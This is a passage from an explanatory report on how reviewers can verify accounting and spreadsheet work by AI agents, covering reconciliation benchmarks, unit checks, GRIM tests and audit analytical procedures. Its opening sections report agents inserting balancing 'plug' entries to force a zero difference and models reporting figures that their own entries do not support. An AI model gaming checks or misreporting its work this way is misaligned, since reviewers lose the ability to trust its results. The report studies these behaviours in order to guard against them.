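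AccountingBench is limited evidence about current agents because Penrose, which ran it, is a vendor, tested only one company's books, and used models that newer ones have since replaced. The results still show what can happen when an agent must make two records agree before it can continue and is able to change one of them. Better models may use plugs less often, but a reader still couldn't tell from a zero balance whether an agent had used one.

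### FinBalance

*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested a related weakness under more controlled conditions. It used 710 generated sets of documents for fictional businesses, including invoices, bank statements, contracts and opening balances. In 480 sets, the documents were consistent, and the model had to write the accounting entries, cite the documents that supported each one and produce the final balance sheet. The other 230 sets each contained a deliberate contradiction, and the right response was to identify it and leave the balance sheet empty.

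The researchers graded each balance sheet twice. They first compared the model's reported balance sheet with the correct one. Then they used a separate program to apply the model's entries to the opening balances and compared the result with the correct balance sheet. The table shows how often each version was exactly right in the 480 consistent sets.

| Model | Reported balance sheet correct | Balance sheet calculated from the entries correct | Gap in points |
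|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 46.3% | −0.2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 31.0% | 35.0% | 4.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5% | 54.8% | 31.3 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 6.7% | 47.3% | 40.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9% | 29.2% | 26.3 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.3% | 30.2% | 29.0 |

Four models had gaps of 26 to 41 points. They often wrote entries with the right accounts and amounts, then reported a balance sheet that didn't follow from those entries. In a workbook, formulas that calculate every balance from the entries would prevent this error and let the reviewer trace a balance back to its transactions.

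A small gap between the reported and calculated balance sheets did not guarantee good work. Grok 4.3 submitted only 40% of the expected number of entries, so its two balance sheets could agree because both lacked the same transactions. GPT-5's reported and calculated balance sheets were correct almost equally often, but more than half were wrong.

Tumpati and colleagues then tried giving the models feedback. Their program compared each model's reported balance sheet with the one implied by its entries and returned the difference for each section. For example, if a model reported current assets of $48,500 but its entries implied $51,300, the program returned −$2,800. The model was not shown the correct answers and could revise its work once.

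The feedback raised the share of exactly correct balance sheets by 30 to 33 percentage points for the three models tested, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen 3 235B. In 45 cases, Gemini reported a wrong balance sheet even though its entries led to the right one. One round of feedback corrected 84.4% of these, whereas having a program choose the most consistent of three generated answers corrected 28.9%.

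But the models became worse at noticing contradictory documents. The share of contradictions they correctly identified fell by 13 points for Gemini, 17 for Qwen and 52 for Claude Haiku. This part of the experiment used only 23 contradictory sets, so the losses correspond to about 3, 4 and 12 sets. The researchers report that Gemini's loss was not statistically significant. After a second round of feedback, it grew to 21.7 points and was significant.

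The likely reason is that the feedback directed attention to the wrong problem. When a model overlooked a contradiction and submitted a balance sheet, the program returned a list of differences between its figures. The model then tried to make the figures agree instead of checking whether the documents could support any balance sheet. An agent that checks its own workbook can make the same mistake, because a failed balancing check prompts it to make the figures agree but gives it no information about the sources.

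Without feedback, the models found some types of contradiction much more often than others. Across all six models, they identified 98% of the bank statements whose closing balance conflicted with the listed transactions and 80% of the contradictory roll-forward schedules, but only 23% of the cases in which a business claimed back tax without supporting documents. Spotting the tax problem requires knowing which documents should exist, while the bank statement can be checked with arithmetic.

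The fictional documents were cleaner than real ones. Several of the models were small or already old when the study appeared, so the exact percentages may not apply to stronger agents. But the study distinguishes making figures consistent from recognizing that the evidence is inconsistent, two abilities that a single "balanced" label would combine.

### Letting a difference remain

An agent has less reason to invent an explanation if the task allows an unexplained difference as a valid result. The instructions for the bank reconciliation could ask for a complete list of known items and a separate line for any unexplained amount, which need not be zero. The agent would then finish by reporting +$75 on that line. A reviewer could accept that amount, ask for more investigation or reject the deliverable.

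The process also has to accept an unreconciled result. AccountingBench shows that a prohibition may achieve little when the agent still has to pass the check. Software that refuses to continue while any difference remains blocks an agent that reports the difference honestly but lets through one that adds a plug. FinBalance handled this better for contradictory documents by counting an empty balance sheet with a correct explanation as a success. Benchek and colleagues removed 24 tasks in which the model should have refused or asked for more information, so their scores provide little evidence of whether newer agents stop when they should.

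An agent that is allowed to leave differences unexplained could stop searching too early and report every difficult item that way. The reviewer can limit this by asking what the agent compared and by setting an amount above which it has to keep searching or ask for help. This limit should apply to each unmatched line as well as the net remainder. Otherwise, an unmatched $9,075 receipt and an unmatched $9,000 payment would pass as a $75 difference.

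For explained items, the list should identify the line in each record, the supporting document and the reason for the difference. A few tests then catch many false explanations:

- The items and the unexplained remainder add up to the full difference.
- No transaction explains more than one difference.
- A timing item has a date close to the end of the period.
- Each document shows the amount and the parties that the explanation claims.

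If an agent picked an old transaction because its amount filled a gap in March, the transaction would usually fail the date test. An unrelated transaction from the last days of March might pass, so a reviewer would also have to check the documents.

A citation does not guarantee that the cited document supports the entry. In a smaller set of FinBalance tasks, Gemini 3 Flash cited the wrong documents for 52% of the entries whose accounts and amounts were correct. Stronger instructions about citations reduced this error rate by only 1.4 points. Giving the model just the relevant documents reduced it by 26.4 points, which suggests the model had trouble choosing among similar documents. A reviewer with little time should therefore open the evidence for the largest items, including those that cancel each other, before relying on the list.

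The reference record also needs protection. A reviewer can download the bank statement directly from the bank, save it where the agent can read but not change it, and compare the statement's closing balance with the one in the reconciliation. This prevents the agent from editing the statement to match the cash book, but not from adding a plug to the cash book, which it has to be able to edit to do its work.

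A log the agent can't edit partly closes that gap. It would store the first difference, the final difference and every entry the agent made in between. For the sales workbook that lost $60,000 of West invoices, the log would show −$60,000, then a $60,000 line called "adjustment", then zero. The reviewer would see that the agent had added a balancing amount without recovering the 20 invoices.

The next bank statement provides one more test of a reconciliation. The agent has claimed that the $6,200 deposit and the $4,800 payment will appear in early April, and it can't adjust its work to match a statement the bank has not yet issued. A reviewer who keeps the list until the April statement arrives can check both items in less than a minute. The test comes too late for urgent decisions, but it shows whether the agent's explanations deserve trust the following month.

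## Unit, dimension and scale checks

A reconciliation compares two figures on the assumption that both use the same unit. If an agent copies West's sales as dollars when the office recorded them in thousands of dollars, the file and the workbook both show 900, so a control total taken from the file passes. To catch this error, a check has to compare the units as well as the numbers.

### Dimension, unit and scale

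A dimension is a kind of quantity, such as length, time or money. A unit is a fixed amount of that quantity, such as a meter, a minute or a dollar. A scale is a multiplier that applies to a whole column or table, such as "in thousands".

Most units of the same dimension differ by a constant factor. Chambers and Erwig (2009), in *Automatic detection of dimension errors in spreadsheets*, choose a default unit for each dimension and give every other unit a factor. A foot has the factor 0.3048, so 10 feet are 3.048 meters. Scales work the same way, with factors such as 1,000. Temperature is an exception, because converting Celsius to Fahrenheit also requires adding 32. Such exceptions are rare. Of 487 spreadsheets that contained dimensions, only 2 needed a conversion that a single factor couldn't handle.

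A dimension check accepts 3 feet plus 2 meters because both are lengths, but a unit check rejects the sum until someone converts one of them. Neither check detects a difference in scale, such as dollars in one column and thousands of dollars in another, if both columns are labeled "dollars".

### Counting exponents

Dimensional analysis tests a formula by tracking the exponent of each dimension. Speed is length divided by time, so its exponents are 1 for length and −1 for time. Multiplying two quantities adds their exponents, and dividing subtracts them. Squaring doubles the exponents, and taking a square root halves them. Quantities can be added, subtracted or compared only if they have the same exponent for each dimension.

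Speed multiplied by time gives a distance, as it should:

| | Length | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1 | −1 |
| Time | 0 | 1 |
| Product | 1 | 0 |

Ore, Detweiler and Elbaum (2017), in *Lightweight Detection of Physical Unit Inconsistencies without Program Annotations*, found a faulty formula in the software of a robot called Romeo. To calculate the distance to a goal, the code should have squared the distances along two directions, added the squares and taken the square root. But it squared only one of the distances, so it added square meters to meters. The developers corrected the code as soon as the researchers asked about it.

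Suppose the goal is 3 meters east and 4 meters north. The correct distance is √(9 + 16) = 5 meters, but the faulty formula gives √(9 + 4), or about 3.6 meters. In centimeters, the same formula gives √(90,000 + 400), or about 301 centimeters, which is 3.0 meters. The distance changes with the unit even though the robot hasn't moved, which is why terms can be added only if their units have equal exponents.

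The method works equally well for business calculations if each kind of thing that the formula counts has its own column. Suppose a company sells an item for $25 and sells 400 of them a month:

| | Money | Items | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per item | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Items per month | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Product | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The items cancel, leaving $10,000 per month. If the agent then adds a one-time setup fee of $2,000 to get the quarter's revenue, the check fails because the fee is in dollars and the other figure is in dollars per month. Multiplying the monthly figure by 3 months first gives $30,000, so the correct total is $32,000. Without the check, the agent might have reported $12,000.

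A dimension check tests the formula, not the numbers in it. If all 1,200 rows of a column use the same formula, and each column keeps one unit, one test covers every row. But the test can't detect a wrong price or a missing row.

### Units in programming languages and spreadsheets

Some programming languages can check units before a program runs. In F#, a programmer can attach a unit such as meters per second to a number, and the compiler rejects any formula that adds that number to one in seconds. The boost::units library does the same for C++. Both require programmers to write the units into their code, and few do. None of the 213 robot systems that Ore and colleagues examined used a language with built-in units, and only three used boost::units.

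Excel's CONVERT function changes a number from one unit to another, but it doesn't check whether a formula combines compatible units. Researchers have built tools that do, which differ mainly in where they get the units.

**XeLda** calculates the units of a spreadsheet's formulas from the unit the user attaches to each cell that contains a number. As Antoniu, Steckler and colleagues explain in *Validating the Unit Correctness of Spreadsheet Programs*, the tool colors a cell yellow if its formula combines units inconsistently, orange if the calculated unit contradicts the user's label, and purple if the cell depends on a cell with an error.

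**UCheck.** Martin Erwig and Margaret Burnett proposed using a spreadsheet's own row and column headings as units, so that a number under "apples" counts apples. UCheck, which builds on this idea, first works out which headings belong to which cells, then assigns units from those headings (Abraham and Erwig, *How to Communicate Unit Error Messages in Spreadsheets?*). This requires no work from the user, but UCheck has no record that a meter is a length or that an hour contains 60 minutes.

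**Dimension inference.** Chambers and Erwig's tool also reads the headings but interprets them as physical or monetary quantities. It can then use the formulas to work out what the headings leave unclear.

Their example is a sheet of phone plans. The monthly cost is the base fee plus a charge for every minute beyond the free allowance:

cost = base fee + max(hours × 60 − free minutes, 0) × charge

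The units show that the heading "charge" refers to money rather than electricity. The tool adds the last term to the base fee, which is in dollars, so that term must be in dollars too. The expression in parentheses is in minutes, so the charge must be in dollars per minute. The same reasoning shows that 60 must mean minutes per hour.

Suppose a phone plan costs $39 a month, including 1,000 minutes, and each further minute costs $0.40. A customer who talks for 25 hours in a month uses 1,500 minutes and owes $39 + 500 × $0.40 = $239. If the agent's formula doesn't convert hours to minutes, it subtracts 1,000 from 25, replaces the negative result with zero and returns $39. A reviewer could easily accept $39 as a monthly phone bill, but a unit check rejects the formula because it subtracts minutes from hours.

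### The cost of labeling

Users don't have to label every cell with its unit, because formulas determine many of the units. *Understanding and Inferring Units in Spreadsheets*, by Williams, Negreanu and colleagues, gives the example of (A1 + A2) × A3. A1 and A2 must have the same unit to be added, so two labels are enough to determine the units of all three inputs and the result. The paper calls the cells that still need a label critical cells. Across 1,936 workbooks from the energy company Enron, the median number of critical cells per workbook was 16 and the mean was 102.

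Even that was probably too much work for most people who build spreadsheets. An agent can do most of this work by writing a unit beside each input as it enters the number, but the reviewer still has to confirm that the labels are right. If comparing a label with its source takes 20 seconds, 16 labels take about five minutes and 102 take 34 minutes.

Williams and colleagues show that an automatic labeling tool reduces the user's effort if it makes mistakes less often than unit errors would otherwise occur. This result assumes, among other simplifications, that fixing a wrong label takes no longer than fixing a unit error. They used a unit error rate of 42.5%, from Chambers and Erwig's evaluation, but that figure is probably too high for ordinary spreadsheets.

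### What the tools found

Chambers and Erwig tested their tool on 40 spreadsheets from a public collection. It reported 21 errors in 17 of the 40 (42.5%). Three of these were false alarms. The remaining 18 errors appeared in 105 cells, because users had copied the faulty formulas across rows or columns. The researchers inspected all 40 by hand and found no dimension errors that the tool had missed.

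These results overstate how well the tool would work unaided. In 10 of the 40 spreadsheets it couldn't match the headings to the numbers, so the researchers supplied that information themselves. The article also describes the sample inconsistently, in one passage as a random selection from 1,977 spreadsheets with formulas, and in another passage and the appendix as a selection from the 487 that also contained dimensions. If the second description is right, the tool would report an error in closer to 10% of all spreadsheets with formulas (17/40 × 487/1,977).

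A confirmed unit error can also leave the numbers correct. Antoniu and colleagues tried XeLda on 22 worksheets, many of them from a published book on scientific spreadsheets, and found real errors in three. In two, a heading had the wrong unit. In the third, a formula's range included an extra blank cell. A wrong heading may still cause harm later, for example if an agent reads it and converts figures that are already correct.

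Ore and colleagues conducted a much larger search in robot software. Many robot programs share the same libraries, whose documentation gives the units of speeds, positions and forces. The researchers entered the units of 246 such quantities into their tool once, which took three to four days. The tool then followed those units through 934,124 lines of code in 213 systems and reported inconsistencies in 11% of the systems.

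| Tool's confidence | Reports | Real inconsistencies | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 46 | 40 (87%) | 6 |
| Low | 171 | 64 (37%) | 107 |

Most of the low-confidence false alarms came from variables and constants with no stated unit. One program used a time and the constant 10,000 in a calculation, then stored the result in a field that the shared library defines as a speed. The 10,000 could have been a unit conversion factor, but nothing in the code labeled it as one. An agent can avoid this problem in a workbook by putting each constant in its own labeled cell, such as "60 minutes per hour", instead of typing the number into a formula.

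The researchers couldn't count the errors the tool missed. There may be many, since Kate, Ore and colleagues (2018) later observed that the tool assigned units to only a small fraction of the variables outside the shared libraries. Some of the real inconsistencies were harmless. Ore and colleagues showed eight examples to ten robotics researchers, who called the inconsistency a problem in 56% of their answers, said "maybe" in 34% and said it wasn't a problem in 10%.

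Language models can supply labels that programmers left out of their code. The security firm Trail of Bits has released a plugin for Claude in which the model labels code with dimensions and a mechanical procedure then looks for mismatches. *Try our new dimensional analysis Claude plugin* reports that the plugin found 93% of a set of errors from the firm's real audits, compared with 50% for ordinary prompts. These are the developer's own figures, and the detection rate doesn't measure false alarms. The test also used existing code, so it doesn't show how often agents make unit errors in their own work. Still, the gain suggests that an agent should label the quantities first and apply fixed rules to the labels, instead of just reading through its formulas for mistakes.

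### The Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter on September 23, 1999, as it arrived at Mars. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traced the loss to a file that one team passed to another in the wrong unit.

The spacecraft used spinning flywheels to control its orientation. It occasionally had to fire small thrusters to slow the wheels, and each firing slightly changed its path. Ground software calculated the impulse of each firing (force multiplied by time) and wrote it to a file, which the navigation team used to estimate where the spacecraft was.

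The specification for the file required newton seconds, but the software wrote pound-force seconds. One pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so the navigators underestimated the effect of each firing by that factor. Suppose a firing had an impulse of 10 pound-force seconds, or 44.5 newton seconds. At its launch mass of 629 kilograms, the orbiter would change speed by about 7.1 centimeters per second. The navigators' software would treat the 10 as newton seconds and calculate a change of only 1.6 centimeters per second.

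The thrusters fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators had expected, and the errors added up over the journey. The team planned for a closest approach of 226 kilometers above Mars. During the last week, its estimate fell to between 150 and 170 kilometers, and an hour before arrival it was as low as 110. After the loss, a calculation with the corrected unit gave 57 kilometers, below the minimum of 80 the spacecraft needed to survive.

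A label alone would not have prevented the error, because the specification already named the correct unit and the navigators assumed that the file followed it. If the software had labeled the file "newton seconds", the label would have been wrong, and every later unit check would have passed. A dimension check would have passed even with a correct label, since both units measure impulse. A correct label would have helped only if the receiving software had compared it with the specified unit.

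Two other checks could have exposed the mismatch. The first is a test with a known answer. The engineers could have run the ground software on a firing of exactly 44.5 newton seconds and checked the number in the file. A result of 10 would have revealed the wrong unit before launch. NASA found no sign that anyone had tested the software end to end in this way.

The second check is a comparison with a separate calculation. The spacecraft's own software used metric units correctly and sent its calculated speed changes to Earth, but the navigators didn't know this until long after launch. NASA concluded that an early comparison of these figures with the tracking data might have uncovered the problem. Comparing them with speed changes based on the ground file would have been more direct. Suppose three firings gave these results:

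| Firing | From the spacecraft (cm/s) | From the ground file (cm/s) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.12 | 1.60 | 4.45 |
| 2 | 3.56 | 0.80 | 4.45 |
| 3 | 5.34 | 1.20 | 4.45 |

When two sets of figures disagree, an agent should divide them as well as subtract them. If one set uses the wrong unit and the two units differ only by a factor, the differences will vary but the ratio will be constant. Random errors rarely produce a constant ratio. A steady ratio of 1,000 suggests a wrong scale, 60 suggests that minutes were confused with hours, and 1.2 might mean that one set includes a 20% tax.

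The comparison with the spacecraft's figures is not fully independent, because both calculations relied on the manufacturer's thruster data, and an error in that data would have affected both. Tracking from Earth was a better reference in that respect, but it measured movement only along the line between Earth and the spacecraft, and the thrusters pushed mostly at right angles to that line.

Some warning signs appeared. Within a week of first using the file in April 1999, the navigators saw that it understated the effect of the firings. Later, calculations based on a single type of tracking data repeatedly put the spacecraft closer to Mars than other calculations did. The team discussed such conflicts by email instead of reporting them through the formal system, and nobody resolved them. In NASA JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, the laboratory's director, Edward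 Stone, stressed the failure to recognize and correct what he called a simple error. An error in an agent's workbook can also go uncorrected if a check fails and nobody has to explain why before using the figures.

### Errors within one dimension

Many errors leave the dimension unchanged, so the check misses them unless the label carries more information.

| Error | Label that misses it | Labels that expose it |
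|---|---|---|
| Adding thousands to millions | Dollars | Thousand dollars; million dollars |
| Adding gross to net amounts | Dollars | Dollars including tax; dollars excluding tax |
| Adding nominal to inflation-adjusted money | Dollars | 2026 dollars; 2020 dollars |
| Adding percent to percentage points | % | % of the previous rate; % of all loans |
| Adding torque to energy | Newton meters | Joules per radian; joules |
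| Omitting the ½ in the formula for kinetic energy | Joules | None |

Torque is a turning force, and multiplying it by the angle of the turn gives energy. Because angles have no physical dimension, torque and energy have the same dimensions. Labeling torque as energy per radian, the standard unit of angle, distinguishes them.

Percentages also need a label showing what they are a percentage of. If 4% of a bank's loans are in default and the rate rises by 10%, the new rate is 4.4%. If it rises by 10 percentage points, the new rate is 14%. An agent that adds 4% and 10% gets 14% in both cases. With labels in the table, the addition fails the unit check in the first case, because the 4% is a percentage of all loans and the 10% is a percentage of the previous rate.

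More detailed labels force the agent to include a conversion, but they don't always show that the conversion is right. There are always 60 minutes in an hour, so a tool can reject any other number, but the factor between 2020 dollars and 2026 dollars depends on a price index. If prices rose by 25%, $100 in 2020 dollars is $125 in 2026 dollars. An agent that types 1.52 instead of 1.25 gets $152, and the units still match. The reviewer has to check factors like this, including exchange rates and tax rates, against a source.

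A unit check can catch a missing factor of 2 only if the 2 counts something. Suppose a technician makes five visits to a customer 40 kilometers away. The total distance is 40 kilometers per leg × 2 legs per visit × 5 visits = 400 kilometers. Without the 2, the result is 200, but its unit is kilometers times visits per leg, so the check fails. If the agent had labeled the 40 as "kilometers" and left the 2 and the 5 without units, the wrong result would pass. A unit check also can't catch a missing ½ in the formula for kinetic energy, ½mv², because the ½ doesn't count anything and so has no unit.

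Labels can also record which object a number belongs to. Chambers and Erwig describe a spreadsheet that calculates how far several cars can travel by multiplying the gallons in each tank by the car's miles per gallon. If a formula multiplies a Camry's gallons by a VW Bug's miles per gallon, the result is still in miles, so a dimension check misses the error. Labeling each number with the name of its car makes the error visible. *Combining Spatial and Semantic Label Analysis* reports a later test by Chambers and Erwig, in which checking labels and dimensions together could find significantly more errors than checking dimensions alone.

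Robot software has a similar problem with positions. Two positions in meters may be measured from different origins, such as the robot's base and its camera, and adding them gives a meaningless result. *PhysFrame* (Kate, Chinn and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that checks these reference frames. In 180 projects, the tool reported 190 inconsistencies, of which 154 were real.

The added detail can also cause false alarms. Chambers and Erwig give the example of a table that adds hourly passes and day passes. Their tool rejects the sum because it treats "hourly" and "day" as different units of time, although the user only wants the total number of passes. An agent can avoid this by labeling both columns "passes", but that label would be too coarse for a formula that calculates revenue from a price per day pass. The right amount of detail depends on which differences matter to the result.

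Even the most detailed labelling system can't detect a false label. If the South office's amounts include tax but the agent labels them "excluding tax", it can add them to North's net amounts without triggering a warning. The control total also passes, because the agent copied every amount correctly. A reviewer can find the error by opening one South invoice and checking whether the workbook shows the amount before or after tax.

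## Cross-estimates, bounds and reasonableness tests

A false label can pass every unit check, but a reviewer can still test whether the figure under it is plausible. If the South office's amounts are labelled as excluding tax but include it, its average invoice may look too high compared with last year's. Without an exact reference figure, plausibility may be all that a reviewer can test.

A cross-estimate checks whether a result is plausible by roughly recalculating it from different inputs. Bounds and reasonableness tests only compare the result with a limit. A correct figure can't cross a bound, but it can occasionally fail a reasonableness test, because that limit comes from experience, for example that quarterly sales rarely grow by more than 20%.

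Multiplying the merged workbook's invoice count of 1,200 by the workbook's own average invoice amount gives the workbook's total whatever the invoices contain, so it is not a cross-estimate.

### Bounds

A figure outside a true bound must be wrong, so the reviewer doesn't have to weigh probabilities. Several bounds apply to almost any workbook:

- An average lies between the smallest and largest values.
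- The number of customers billed can't exceed the number of invoices, if each invoice goes to one customer.
- A part can't exceed the whole, if no part is negative.

A share of a total can exceed 100% when some of the parts are negative. If North earns a profit of $120,000 and West loses $20,000, the total profit is $100,000 and North's share is 120%. The 100% limit is therefore a valid check on shares of sales but not on shares of profit.

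Bounds need no outside data, but they catch only extreme errors. West's share of sales is 26.5%, but any wrong figure from 0% to 100% would also pass. A narrower limit catches more. When the agent copies West's sales figure, which is in thousands, as if it were in dollars, the average West invoice drops to $3. That fails a $50 minimum, set because the company has never billed less. But the minimum will cause false alarms if the company starts selling a $20 service.

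### The GRIM test for impossible averages

The mean of n whole numbers must be a multiple of 1/n, because their sum is a whole number. Brown and Heathers (2016) used this fact to test published research and named the method GRIM, for granularity-related inconsistency of means.

Suppose an agent reports that 35 customers rated a service from 1 to 7, with a mean of 4.27. The ratings would have to add up to 4.27 × 35 = 149.45. The nearest possible sums are 149 and 150, which give means of 4.26 and 4.29, so no set of 35 whole-number ratings has a mean that rounds to 4.27.

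The test loses power as the number of ratings, n, grows. There are 100 possible two-decimal endings, and the mean of n whole numbers can have only n of them when n is below 100. A random wrong mean therefore has a 35% chance of passing with 35 ratings and an 80% chance with 80. With 100 or more ratings, every two-decimal mean is possible. If each customer's score is the average of four questions, 35 customers give 140 whole numbers, so the test can't detect anything.

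A reported percentage can be checked against the sample size. An agent can't correctly report that 35% of 19 respondents agreed, because 6 out of 19 is 32% and 7 out of 19 is 37%.

In *The GRIM Test*, Brown and Heathers applied the method to 260 recent articles from leading psychology journals. Only 71 contained figures they could test. Of those, 36 had at least one inconsistent mean and 16 had several.

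An inconsistent mean shows that the reported numbers can't all be right, but not which one is wrong or why. If two of the 35 customers skipped the question, 33 ratings with a sum of 141 would give a mean of 4.27, so the mean would be correct and the stated sample size wrong. Programs also differ in how they round. The mean of eight ratings that add up to 25 is exactly 3.125, which some software rounds to 3.13 and some to 3.12, so the test should accept both. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, discusses such borderline failures and misapplications of the test.

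### A cross-estimate of the quarter's sales

Suppose the three sales offices report issuing 1,200 invoices, and the company's bank reports that customers' payments over the past year averaged about $3,000 per invoice. Multiplying the two gives an estimate of $3.6 million. The workbook shows $3.4 million, which is $200,000, or 5.6%, below the estimate.

Whether that is too much depends on how much the average normally varies. Suppose its quarter-to-quarter standard deviation has been 5%, which is $180,000 on this estimate. If the variation follows a bell curve, a tolerance of two standard deviations, or $360,000, produces a false alarm on about 5% of correct workbooks. The table applies that tolerance to the correct workbook and to five wrong ones.

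| Workbook | Total | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | $3,400,000 | −$200,000 | Pass |
| Last 20 West invoices missing | $3,340,000 | −$260,000 | Pass |
| Provisional South file | $3,360,000 | −$240,000 | Pass |
| 25 South invoices loaded twice | $3,475,000 | −$125,000 | Pass |
| West's thousands copied as dollars | $2,500,900 | −$1,099,100 | Fail |
| Subtotals added into the grand total | $6,800,000 | +$3,200,000 | Fail |

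The figure from the workbook with the repeated invoices is closer to the estimate than the correct figure is. A smaller difference is therefore little reason to prefer one figure to another when both are within the tolerance.

On average, losing $60,000 of invoices raises the chance of a failed check only from 4.6% to 5.8%. The estimate's standard deviation would have to be about $15,000, or 0.4% of the total, to catch that loss 98% of the time without more false alarms. Few rough estimates are that precise. A control total from the West office would catch the loss every time.

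The invoice count has to come from the offices. If the reviewer takes it from a workbook that has lost 20 invoices, the estimate and the total both fall by $60,000, the difference is still −$200,000, and the check does not reveal the loss. An agent that builds a sense check from its own figures can easily make this mistake.

The typical payment also has to be a mean, not a median (the middle value). If a few large customers pay most of the money, the median might be only $1,800, and the resulting estimate of $2.16 million would raise a false alarm.

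### How uncertainty adds up

Without an invoice count or a bank record, the reviewer would have to guess more. They might guess that the company has 200 customers who each receive six invoices a quarter for an average of $3,000, which again gives $3.6 million. Suppose each of the three guesses is uncertain by a factor of 2 at one standard deviation, so about two-thirds of such guesses fall between half and twice the true value.

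Errors in the three factors multiply. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the calculation is simpler on a logarithmic scale, where each factor has a standard deviation of ln 2, or 0.693. If the errors are independent, their squares add:

√(0.693² + 0.693² + 0.693²) = 1.20

Converting back gives e^1.20, or about 3.3, so the $3.6 million estimate is uncertain by a factor of about 3.3 at one standard deviation, which gives a range of about $1.1 million to $12 million.

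The combined factor is less than 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 because independent errors often partly offset. If all three guesses came from the same exaggerated sales brochure, they could all be too high, and the combined factor could be as large as 8.

With a tolerance of two standard deviations, the check fails only if the estimate and the workbook differ by a factor of more than 11. The next table shows how often that happens, assuming a normal distribution on a log scale.

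| Error in the workbook's total | Check fails |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| 20% too high | 4.8% |
| 2 times too high | 8% |
| 10 times too high | 47% |
| 100 times too high | 97% |
| 1,000 times too high | More than 99.9% |

If a total passes the check, the reviewer learns almost nothing about whether it is off by 20%, because the check fails about as often without such an error as with one. But the same estimate, which took less than a minute, almost certainly catches a total in the wrong scale.

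A reviewer improves an estimate most by narrowing its most uncertain input. If the reviewer narrows the first two guesses to within 10% but leaves the third uncertain by a factor of 2, the estimate is still uncertain by a factor of 2.03, and narrowing the first two further would hardly help.

### Auditors' analytical procedures

Auditors have a formal routine for cross-estimates, called analytical procedures. *Analytical Procedure Results as Substantive Evidence* (Kinney and Haynes, 1990) reproduces a 1939 manual in which the accounting firm Haskins & Sells told auditors to compare accounts from month to month and investigate every material variation.

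The current international standard is ISA 520. AUASB's *ASA 520 Analytical Procedures* (2020), the Australian version, conforms to it. An auditor who uses such a procedure to look for misstatements has to do four things:

1. Develop an expectation, which ACCA's *Analytical procedures* defines as a prediction of a recorded amount or ratio. The data behind it must be reliable, and the prediction must be precise enough to reveal a material misstatement, meaning one large enough to matter to readers of the accounts.
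2. Set a threshold, which serves as the tolerance.
3. Compare the recorded amount with the expectation.
4. Investigate any larger difference by asking managers about it, getting evidence for their answers and doing further tests if necessary.

One of the standard's examples is the rent from an apartment building. Suppose the building has 50 apartments at $1,500 a month, and 4% of them are empty on average. The auditor expects 50 × $1,500 × 12 × 0.96 = $864,000 for the year and decides to investigate any difference over $20,000. If the ledger shows $792,000, that is $72,000 less than expected, exactly one month's rent for the occupied apartments. The auditor would first check whether a month's rent was left out of the ledger.

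This procedure gives persuasive evidence because the number of apartments and the rents are easy to verify and together nearly determine the total. Under the standard, comparing profit margins gives weaker evidence, but it can support other evidence.

Public-company audits in the United States follow a separate standard, *AS 2305* from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which gives more detail about the independence of data. Auditors have to consider whether the data came from outside the company and, if not, whether it came from people who aren't responsible for the amount under audit. In one example, an auditor estimates sales from production statistics or the floor area of the shops.

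An estimate made from separate records can reveal sales that never entered the books, which counts and control totals miss. If the South office's billing system lost all of March's sales, an estimate from the warehouse's shipments would be far higher than the recorded sales.

The US standard also favors detailed comparisons over broad ones, since offsetting factors can hide a misstatement in a company-wide total. A $60,000 loss is a third of a standard deviation on the $3.6 million estimate. If the whole loss falls in West's March sales of $320,000 and a separate estimate of those sales is uncertain by 10%, the loss is almost two standard deviations. But nine comparisons, one for each region and month, produce more false alarms. If each has a 4.6% chance of failing on correct figures and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 34%.

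All these procedures assume that a past relationship still holds unless there is a known reason it doesn't. Kinney and Haynes ask whether auditors must search for such reasons or only be aware of the obvious ones. If the owner of the apartment building raised rents by 5% in July, the right expectation would be $885,600. A ledger showing $864,000 would match the old expectation exactly but be missing $21,600.

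According to AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a proposed revision of the international standard would cap the threshold at performance materiality, an amount that auditors set below overall materiality to leave room for errors they don't find. It would also strengthen the duty to find out whether a larger difference is a misstatement. The work plan of the board that writes the international standards (IAASB, 2026) schedules the final text for the last quarter of 2027.

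### How many misstatements they reveal

Auditors have long regarded analytical procedures as powerful. They have consistently claimed, since Hylas and Ashton published an early study of how auditors detect errors in 1982, that these procedures first identify more than 40% of all errors.

That percentage covers only errors that someone eventually found. *Research on the Nature, Characteristics, and Causes of Accounting Errors*, by Caster, Massey and Wright, points out that studies of this kind assume detected errors accurately reflect all significant ones. Suppose auditors find 100 errors, 40 of them through analytical procedures, and another 100 remain hidden. The procedures then found 40% of the detected errors but only 20% of all errors. A count of confirmed errors also leaves out false alarms.

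Simulations avoid both problems because the researchers create the errors and know where they are. Law and Willett's *The Ability of Analytic Review Procedures to Signal Transaction Errors* compared procedures by the errors they missed and the false alarms they raised. The procedures performed worse as the data became noisier, though modeling the process behind the data in more detail seemed to offset some of this. That result supports the preference for detailed estimates, but a simulation can't show how common each kind of error is in real accounts.

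A comparison that passes is weaker evidence than one that fails. Kinney and Haynes quote Blocher and Willingham, who argued that analytical review can help detect a material misstatement but can't confirm that there is none. Only detailed tests, such as examining individual invoices, can do that. Kinney and Haynes worried that auditors were replacing detailed tests with inferior evidence, though they cite two studies in which auditors were reluctant to cut detailed tests even after favorable comparisons.

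The US standard sets similar limits. Analytical procedures alone are unlikely to provide enough evidence for significant risks. They are also poorly suited to detecting fraud, because managers may have adjusted the accounts in ways that distort the relationships being tested. An agent's plug can have the same effect if it brings a total back into the expected range.

Examining more items also makes a detailed test more precise. The uncertainty from a random sample of invoices shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so examining four times as many invoices halves it. Repeating an estimate with the same bank average doesn't reduce its uncertainty.

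### Estimates that drift toward the answer

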